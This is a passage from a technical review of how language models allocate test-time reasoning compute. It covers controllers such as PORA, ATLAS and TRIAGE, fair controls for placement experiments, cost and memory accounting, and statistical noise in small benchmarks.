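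Q + 0.05 · G − p_O · O − p_H · H ≥ 0

O is the extra compute that long reasoning would use, as a share of the remaining budget, scaled down as the task nears its end. H measures how far a long turn now would leave the agent short of the compute it needs for even brief reasoning on later turns. The network learns the weights on these two terms, p_O and p_H, which both start at 0.05.

In the memory tasks, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens and can use 128 or 1,024 of them on each turn. With 4,000 tokens and 10 turns left, O is 0.20 and H is zero, so at the starting prices long reasoning needs a predicted benefit of at least 0.010. With 1,500 tokens left, O is 0.54 and H is 0.08, and the required benefit rises to 0.031.

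| Setting | Always short | Always long | PORA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value memory, 155 questions | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 44.5% |
| Vector memory, 155 questions | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Summary memory, 155 questions | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 63.9% |
| Programming, 126 problems | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Retail, 40 conversations | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
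| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Yan and colleagues report that PORA beats existing methods by 17.4 to 32.9 points on the memory tasks. Most of that lead doesn't come from allocation, since their agent also beats those methods easily when it always reasons briefly. The proper comparison is with fixed allowances, where PORA's results are mixed. It did clearly better on vector memory but lost to long reasoning on summary memory. On programming, it solved one more problem than long reasoning with 50.6% fewer tokens, so the saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

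They also retrained the programming controller after shuffling the measured differences among states. The retrained controller solved 83 problems, compared with 93 for PORA and 86 for an agent that always reasoned briefly. It used 0.29 million tokens, compared with PORA's 0.51 million, so part of the loss may come from choosing long reasoning less often. But it solved fewer problems than the always-short agent despite using slightly more tokens, which suggests that it also matters which turns get long reasoning.

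There was very little training data. Each paired run happened only once, and the final controller for a set of application tasks learned from ten pairs, only two of which differed in quality. On vector memory, halving the learned prices cut accuracy by 8.4 points and doubling them cut it by 5.2, so the good result there may depend on a lucky setting.

### Several questions in one trace

Ares and PORA add a trained controller to the agent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether reasoning models can divide a budget without one. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value for each question and one token budget for the whole reasoning trace. The models could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to them. The answers came after the trace and didn't count towards the budget.

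Fan and colleagues estimated how many tokens each question received by splitting each trace at every mention of a question number. They then measured which features of a question correlated with higher token counts. The correlations below are averages over all seven models. Those for position control for difficulty, and vice versa.

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
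| Effort and later position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones, partly because a model that runs out of tokens never reaches the end. Harder questions got more tokens, but difficulty had little influence on which question a model started with. Fan and colleagues conclude that models react to difficulty once they start a question but don't plan for it. Point values had almost no effect.

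Working in order does no harm if the early questions are the best ones to answer. To test whether they were, Fan and colleagues ran each question separately with a limit of 40,960 tokens and calculated points per token for those the model got right. For example, a 12-point question that takes 3,000 tokens yields 4 points per thousand tokens, while a 5-point question that takes 500 yields 10. On the 10-question exams, the overlap between the questions that models worked on and the highest-yielding ones was 59%, the same as expected by chance. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it ran them separately with the 40,960-token limit.

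On 20-question exams, advising the five smaller models to plan their budget raised the share of questions on which they did substantial work from 40% to 54%. However, they still tended to solve questions in the order listed, and their effort became even less related to point value. When easy questions carried the most points, moving the hard ones to the front lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points on average, because the models kept working through the questions in order.

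Comparing these habits with an equal split gives a rough measure of their effect on scores. With five questions, models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they shared the budget freely than when they solved each question separately with a fifth of the tokens. With 20 questions, every model scored lower with the shared budget than with the equal split, by 5.0 points on average. Poor allocation may not explain the whole difference, because separate prompts also keep the other questions from distracting the model.

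### Committing to a plan in advance

In the exam, a model has to solve problems and manage its budget at the same time. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) separates the two tasks. A model sees up to 30 problems and, without solving any of them, writes a plan that lists which ones to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta have already run the same model once on every problem, so they can calculate how the plan would have turned out.

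In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had used to attempt every problem. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a plan made with full knowledge of token use and results. Across 20 models in 30 configurations and four benchmarks, plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget applied. When the limit the model set for each problem also applied, the average fell to −0.60. Under that rule, a model that sets aside 4,000 tokens for a problem that took 5,000 gets no credit and loses the 4,000.

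The scores fall below zero partly because of how they are calculated. The models' plans must follow a limit for each problem, but the random orders they are compared with have no such limits. A model's token use also varies from run to run, so no planner could predict exactly how many tokens it used in one earlier run. A model that knew its limit might also have written a shorter solution.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta avoided some of these difficulties in another test, which kept each plan's chosen problems and their order but gave every problem an equal share of the budget. This recovered 57% of the efficiency lost when the limits became binding, so the models' own token estimates worked worse than an equal split. Giving each problem the number of tokens it actually used, plus 20%, recovered 89%.

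Even in pools made up entirely of problems the model had already solved, plans with binding limits scored below zero in 66 of 71 cases, so choosing which problems to skip was not the only difficulty. Extended reasoning usually made the models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them leave out unanswerable questions, raising the share left out from 26% to 47% across ten models that ran with and without it.

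### Letting a model direct its own computation

Other systems let a model make allocation decisions one at a time, as results come in. In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), a model called the orchestrator can only ask a solver for a fresh solution to the original problem or stop and write the final answer. Each solver sees only the problem, while the orchestrator sees every solution so far. In the main tests, the orchestrator and solvers are all Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the limit is eight solutions.

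| Benchmark | One solution | ATLAS | Self-Refine, fixed number of rounds | Model chooses from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified | 48.0% | 56.0%, $1.59 | 58.0% | 58.0%, $3.71 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1% | 82.3%, $0.53 | 82.3% | 81.1%, $1.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.3% | 85.9%, $0.35 | 85.4% | 77.2%, $0.97 |
| BabyVision | 19.6% | 23.7%, $0.27 | 21.1% | 23.2%, $0.56 |

The dollar figures are the average cost per question. ATLAS cost at most about half as much as always generating eight solutions, and was more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. On HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, both fixed methods beat it by two points. Stopping early seems to save money without a consistent effect on accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, 89% of runs stopped exactly when correct solutions first formed a majority.

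Giving the orchestrator more choices raised accuracy. When it could also pick the solver model, accuracy on HLE-Verified rose to 60.0%, though access to stronger solvers may explain part of the gain. When it could instead give each new solver a specific instruction, accuracy reached 60.0% on HLE-Verified and 89.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at slightly lower cost than the basic version. An instruction can direct a solver to the step on which earlier solutions disagree, so this version comes close to choosing where within a trace to spend compute.

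The Meta-Reasoning Agent, from Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gives its controller much more to do. Workers solve, check or repair, and the software stores everything they produce. The controller then repeats four stages:

1. **Assess.** It updates a short account of what the run has established.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next pieces of work, without seeing the remaining budget.
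3. **Evaluate.** It picks the piece that seems most worthwhile for the budget left, an informal use of the value-of-computation rule.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results they will see.

If a proof depends on one doubtful lemma, for example, the controller can send a worker only that lemma and the argument around it. The main baseline, the Direct Control Agent, has the same workers but chooses each action in a single call that includes the full history. Both systems could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The controller's calls counted towards the limit.

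| Benchmark (direct → Meta-Reasoning) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini, long chains of reasoning | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Twelve gains out of twelve are unlikely to be due to chance. But the two systems used different amounts of compute under the same limit. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them with every model. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes the related problem that multi-agent systems don't necessarily beat a single agent when both use the same number of reasoning tokens.

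Extra calls can't be the whole explanation, because direct control sometimes gained little from them. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, direct control went from 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's score rose from 56.6% to 67.2% over the same range of limits. It was well behind at the smallest limit, where its planning left fewer calls for the work itself. It also did worse on chess problems, where Dahal and colleagues suspect that repeated checking led it to abandon right answers.

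### What separates success from failure

A stronger model doesn't seem to be enough to allocate effort well. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to choose the effort for each turn, both did worse than constant medium effort on three of the four benchmarks. Their small router did better because of its training. Without that training, the same model's success rate on retail tasks fell from 54.8% to 41.7%. In ATLAS, replacing the Sonnet orchestrator with the stronger Opus 4.6 or the weaker Haiku changed accuracy by no more than about three points on any benchmark tested. On HLE-Verified, Haiku did slightly better than Sonnet.

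Wen and colleagues favor a separate controller, arguing that training a model to regulate its own effort mixes that skill with problem-solving and may disturb its reasoning. The exam results fit this view, but TRIAGE is evidence against it as a full explanation, because the planning call there only plans and still produces poor plans.

The evidence that storing results helps is indirect. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's controller often reread its own notes, and its stored work let later workers build on earlier ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the controller's verdict ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence. Direct control could also store work and pass it on, but rarely did. The comparison changes the four stages, the short account and the controller's access to memory at once, so it can't show which of them matters,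 as Dahal and colleagues acknowledge. Qin and colleagues credit the orchestrator's view of the whole run, because handing the final answer to a separate model didn't help much. Doing so gained one correct answer on HLE-Verified, lost three on LiveCodeBench and made no difference on the other two benchmarks.

The kind of decision may matter more than any of these. ATLAS chooses between one more solution and stopping, PORA between two allowances, and Ares among three levels, and each receives new results before choosing again. TRIAGE requires up to 30 token forecasts with no feedback. The exam allows a model to change its plan, but the model has to track its own token use, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can't count tokens reliably. The Meta-Reasoning Agent and its baselines received regular reports of their remaining budget. None of the exam prompts provided a running count,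 so it is unclear how much of the failure on the exam came from poor judgement and how much from failing to track the budget.

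## How to test whether placement helped, and what fair tests show

Methods for choosing where to spend compute usually change other things too. They may add a scoring model, weight the final vote or stop some traces early, and any of these can raise accuracy by itself. To show that placement made the difference, a researcher has to keep the model, the total compute and the rule for choosing the final answer the same, and change only where the extra compute goes.

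### Controls for a placement test

The rule for selecting the final answer is easy to overlook. Liang and colleagues reported higher accuracy for STEP, for example, but the gain seemed to come more from its weighted vote than from pruning. Bilal and colleagues found that their adaptive system beat uniform sampling on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMO-Bench, but the system also chose its own tools and search strategies, so its lead is weak evidence about where to spend compute. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) has a better control. It compares a sampler that may draw up to eight answers with one that always draws eight, and both select the final answer the same way.

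A second control tests whether the choice of location matters. *AERA* (2026) describes one for a system that decides when to stop sampling for each question. The control shuffles the system's chosen stopping points among the questions, so every budget occurs exactly as often as before but no longer goes to the question the system chose it for.

The same idea would work inside a trace. If a method branches at three points in each trace, the control would also branch three times, but at the points where the method branched in some other trace, with positions measured as fractions of trace length.

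A fair test compares a method with an even split as well as with its shuffled version, because uneven budgets can do harm when they go to the wrong places. Suppose each attempt at a question has a 20% chance of being right, and a perfect checker finds any right answer. If two such questions get eight attempts each, the system solves 83% of them on average. If one gets four attempts and the other gets 12, the average falls to 76%. A method that produces uneven budgets could therefore beat its shuffled version and still lose to an even split.

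| Compare the method with | What a win would show |
|---|---|
| The same branches at shuffled locations | The choice of location matters |
| The same compute spread evenly along the trace | Concentrating compute is better than spreading it |
| Complete independent traces at the same total cost | Branching is better than starting again |

Few published tests come close to isolating the effect of placement. Fork-Think moved the fork while keeping the number of answers and the vote the same, and accuracy did not change. Gambit outperformed STEP with the same scorer, but it also pruned on a schedule and weighted the vote differently. In on-policy distillation, random branch points did worse than chosen ones, but the branches were used only as training data. The PRM-guided searches that Cinquin and colleagues tested did not clearly beat best-of-8, and most of them used more tokens.

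### Success, information and cost

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) reviews what a team dividing a budget can learn from scaling studies. Emadi found three recurring mismatches between what researchers measure and what the team needs to know. Researchers count success before the system has chosen an answer, give the system information it won't have in deployment, or leave out some of the resources it uses.

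The first mismatch comes from coverage, the share of questions for which at least one candidate answer is right. In one of Emadi's examples, the budget is 12 units of compute, and each candidate takes one unit to generate and has a 20% chance of being right. The weaker of two selectors uses 0.1 units per candidate and picks a right answer 65% of the time when there is one. The stronger selector uses 0.8 units per candidate and picks a right answer 95% of the time when there is one. The budget allows ten candidates with the weaker selector and six with the stronger one. Coverage is higher with ten candidates (89.3% compared with 73.8%), but the system with the stronger selector returns a right answer more often (70.1% compared with 58.0%).

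Adaptive allocation can widen the gap between coverage (how often at least one attempt is right) and the accuracy of the answers users receive. If it gives hard questions many attempts, coverage rises even when a vote would still return a wrong answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) compares methods by coverage, and its best-of-N baseline picks answers with a reward oracle. Its results are therefore much better evidence of how often a model produces a right answer than of how often a user would get one. The gap may be small for programming tasks with good tests, because the tests can identify a working program.

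Scoring also depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Emadi describes a system that generates candidates one at a time and returns the first one its checker accepts. If 20% of candidates are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones, about 82% of returned answers are right, whatever the limit on attempts. Raising the limit therefore produces more right answers and more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −5, each extra attempt has an expected value of 0.18 − 5 × 0.04 = −0.02, even before counting compute. The extra attempts would still raise the system's score on a benchmark that treats wrong and missing answers alike.

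The second mismatch is about information. A rule that knows the answers is useful for estimating how much a method could improve, as long as researchers label the rule as undeployable, as *AERA* does. Such a rule can also help find the cause of a failure. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute among questions and found at least 13 with rules that give the hardest questions the most attempts. On hard workloads, the best of these rules achieved at most 13% of the possible gain over an equal split, even when Bae supplied the true success rates. Better estimates of difficulty would not have fixed the rules, because they were wrong for those workloads.

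For the third mismatch, Emadi suggests checking whether the missing costs could reverse the result. If method A appears to save S compared with method B, and u_A and u_B are the costs left out for each, then A is still no more expensive as long as:

u_A − u_B ≤ S

In Snell and colleagues' best result, the strategy saved 192 samples per question, not counting the 2,048 used to estimate each question's difficulty. It would therefore save compute overall only if a system could use each estimate at least 11 times. That is plausible for a test suite that developers run repeatedly, but not for new questions from users.

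Training compute can matter too, though it matters less when spread over many questions. Suppose training a step scorer takes as much compute as answering 10,000 questions, and the scorer then saves 20% of the compute on each question. The savings equal the training compute after 50,000 questions.

### Tokens, memory and time

Researchers must also decide which resource to keep equal. The table shows Liang and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2025, with up to 64 traces per problem.

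| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 86.7% | 1.45 million | 1,430 |
| DeepConf | 90.0% | 0.84 million | 933 |
| Slim-SC | 86.7% | 0.96 million | 767 |
| STEP | 88.3% | 1.13 million | 675 |

The three pruning methods rank in opposite orders by tokens generated and by time taken. DeepConf generates the fewest tokens but takes the longest, partly because of its warm-up traces. STEP generates the most tokens but is the fastest, because its traces never wait for memory.

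Token counts also treat early and late tokens alike. To generate each token, the processor reads the stored keys and values for all the text before it, so late tokens require more memory traffic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, estimate the traffic for N traces, each L_out tokens long, that start from a prompt of L_in tokens:

C_mem = 2 · L_in · L_out · D + N · L_out² · D

D is the size of the cache per token. The first term covers reading the prompt, which all the traces share, and the second covers reading each trace's own text. Sadhukhan and colleagues multiply this total by the ratio of the processor's computing speed to its memory speed, then add the result to the number of arithmetic operations.

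Their formula also works for branching if we treat a shared prefix as the prompt. Suppose one system writes 64 complete traces of 25,000 tokens each, and another writes one prefix of 20,000 tokens and 64 continuations of 5,000 tokens. If we ignore the question itself and set D to 1, the costs are:

| Measure | Complete traces | Branches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1.6 million | 0.34 million | 4.7 |
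| Memory traffic, if the branches share reads of the prefix | 40 billion | 2.2 billion | 18 |
| Memory traffic, if each branch reads the prefix separately | 40 billion | 14.8 billion | 2.7 |

A token count can make branching look worse or better than it is, depending on the serving software. An early branch and a late one with equal token counts can also use quite different amounts of compute.

Counting memory changes which model looks best as well. Small models have large caches for their size. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up another 3.5. The 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger Qwen3 model was a better use of resources than longer or additional traces. The threshold was 7 billion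 for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Many placement experiments use models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, so a larger model with ordinary sampling would often be a useful extra baseline. (For additional traces, Sadhukhan and colleagues measured coverage, which probably makes repeated sampling look better than it would in use.)

Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, argue for the same reason that researchers should report response time and cost per token as well as total compute. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a system that accounts for both tokens and time when choosing a method and a budget for each question. The system did better than fixed strategies but fell short of an ideal chooser because it had to estimate how useful each option would be.

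### How much a 30-problem contest can show

One problem in a 30-problem contest is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a different set of problems could easily have favoured another method. For an accuracy p on n problems, with one answer to each, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 85% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is 6.5 points, which gives a 95% range of about 13 points either way. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, all of this error comes from the choice of problems. Usually some of it also comes from random variation in the model's answers.

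Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

A paired comparison runs both methods on the same problems and measures the difference on each one. This removes much of the error from the choice of problems, because two methods tend to fail on the same ones. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. In the example, that standard error would be 6.5 points, compared with 9.2 for two separate sets of problems. By that estimate, a lead of four problems would be just enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

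Even that is too generous for such a small test. An exact test counts only the problems on which the methods differ. If one method solves everything the other does, it must solve six more problems, a lead of 20 points, before the probability of such a lopsided result by chance falls below 5%.

Running each method several times and averaging the scores reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers. The error from the choice of questions remains. In Wang's paired comparisons on MATH-500, the question error was typically less than half the answer error. If the question error were exactly half the answer error on a 30-problem contest, 16 runs of each method would cut the standard error of the difference from 6.5 points to 3.3. More runs could not bring it below 2.9 points, which is the question error alone.

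Sampling more answers to the same problems doesn't increase the number of problems tested. If a researcher treated 64 answers to each of 30 problems as 1,920 independent results, the standard error would appear to be 0.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related results, and recommends reporting the differences between models question by question.

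Averages can still vary a good deal between repeats of the same test. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three repeats with eight answers per problem. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024. Its averages over four contests varied much less, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each and recommend averaging at least ten runs. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, but the upper figure is more likely the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. They also found that one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, which is a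 good reason to rerun a baseline instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.

At 85% accuracy, with one run of each method, a two-point paired difference would need about 1,200 problems to reach the usual significance level. With enough runs to average out the variation in answers, and the same ratio of errors as before, about 250 problems would be enough. Gambit led STEP by an average of 1.4 points on five benchmarks, four of which had about 30 problems each. Pairing and repeated runs don't correct the comparison if researchers tuned a method on the test problems or gave the baseline a poor setting.

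### Majority voting as a baseline

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares a majority vote among all the traces with votes among only the shortest or only the longest, and with a beam search that keeps the most probable partial texts and uses no PRM. Eight open models generated over 30 billion tokens for the experiments, which used AIME 2024, the two 15-problem halves of AIME 2025, and GPQA Diamond.

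They conclude that no strategy always wins. But in their detailed results, a vote among eight traces had the highest accuracy or tied for it in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and it lost each of the other seven by only one to three questions. Voting could easily lose that often by chance even if it were the most accurate of these strategies in every combination, so the results are better evidence that a plain vote is a strong baseline than that no strategy always wins.

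The case for using the shortest trace is that it saves compute, because the system starts eight traces and stops as soon as one finishes. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, Agarwal and colleagues report an average of 10,400 tokens for this method, compared with 106,000 for the full vote. But the shortest trace took about 9,600 tokens to finish, and by then the other seven would each have generated about as many, bringing the total to about 77,000. The reported 10,400 seems to leave out most of these tokens. If so, the method saves about 28% of the tokens rather than 90%, though the user would still get an answer in roughly half the time.

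The relationship between trace length and accuracy also differed between models. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1's short traces were right 61% of the time and its long traces 48%. Qwen3-32B's short traces were right 22% of the time and its long traces 45%. A rule that ends long traces could therefore help one model and hurt another.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the best achievable accuracy rises with the budget. Emadi points out that this has to be true to some extent, because a system can leave extra budget unused. Individual methods can still get worse with more compute. With beam search, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. None of these methods directs compute to particular steps, so the study tests budgets and selection rules much more than placement. Beam search does spend compute within the trace, but it also favours probable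 text, which may be why it failed.

### A cheap model with more compute

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested when a cheap model with extra compute can match a stronger one. They fixed a set of 350 tasks before running any model on them: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 in a computer terminal. They ran five cheap models with a single answer per task, and also with budgets of up to two or four times as many tokens. With the largest budget, a model could write three answers and judge them itself, or criticise and revise one answer if its context window was long enough. The reference was a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5.

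Unlike most earlier researchers, they charged for every call in dollars, including judging and criticism. The cheap model with the best overall results was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one answer | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60, $0.103 | 46 of 60, $0.051 | 52 of 60, $0.176 |
| Programming | 93 of 100, $0.028 | 99 of 100, $0.013 | 99 of 100, $0.027 |
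| App workflows | 148 of 160, $0.097 | 78 of 160, $0.020 | 82 of 160, $0.020 |
| Terminal | 13 of 30, $1.930 | 3 of 30, $0.307 | 3 of 30, $0.363 |

The dollar figures are average costs per task. In mathematics, extra compute closed about half the gap but made Flash more expensive than Opus. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, the same result would cost $0.088, less than Opus, so which model is cheaper depends on the time of day. In programming, Flash did not need extra compute, and Opus also reached 99 once the researchers supplied a missing software library. On workflows and terminal tasks, extra compute barely narrowed the gap.

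The most useful result for placement research comes from Yang and colleagues, who applied different selection rules to the same saved programs. When the cheap models judged their own three programs, they submitted a correct one in 376 of 500 cases, fewer than when they answered once. Keeping the first available program whenever the judge failed to choose raised this to 437, and choosing the program that passed the most public examples raised it to 453, out of 457 cases in which a correct program was available. Changing the selection rule therefore added 77 correct programs, or 15 points, with no change in the generated text. That is larger than most of the gains researchers have attributed to placement, so a method that changes both placement and the selection rule would need a control for each.

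Yang and colleagues' closest test of spending compute within a run had the model review its work after every two turns on app workflows. With these reviews, Flash solved 55 tasks instead of 78, and its cost rose by half. They did not try reviews at selected moments, so the result is evidence only against this fixed schedule. They also ran each configuration only once per task, and they capped each method's budget without matching actual costs. In mathematics, two methods with the same fourfold limit cost Flash 3.5 and 1.9 times as much as a single answer.

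### Frontier models and open-ended work

Most tests of placement inside a trace use open models, partly because many of the methods use token probabilities or hidden states. Most also use mathematics problems with short answers that software can check. Bae leaves open whether even the effects of dividing attempts among questions would be as large for frontier reasoning models.

In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) compared 19 open models on mathematics and science questions, with one trace per question. In 97% of the configurations, wrong traces used more compute than right ones. Some of this extra compute might be available to move, though much of it may have gone to questions the models could not solve anyway.

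The tests on stronger commercial models mostly allocate compute by whole solutions or pieces of work. In ATLAS, Qin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between requesting another solution and stopping. It requested more solutions on harder benchmarks, which is sensible but could happen even if the model were poor at telling which questions within a benchmark needed more work.

Open-ended writing has a more basic difficulty, which is that the samples may differ too little for choosing among them to help. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) drew up to 64 samples per prompt from three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, grouped the samples by meaning and returned a typical member of the largest group. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on 200 MATH-500 problems by 8.5 points. On open-ended prompts, it added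 at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for any model, because nearly all the samples meant the same thing. Branching within a trace would have the same problem if the continuations differed only in wording.

A 7-billion-parameter model gave equally uniform answers. A version of the 3-billion-parameter model without instruction training gave more varied answers, so the uniformity seems to come from instruction training rather than model size. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but lowered their quality by 0.64 points overall.
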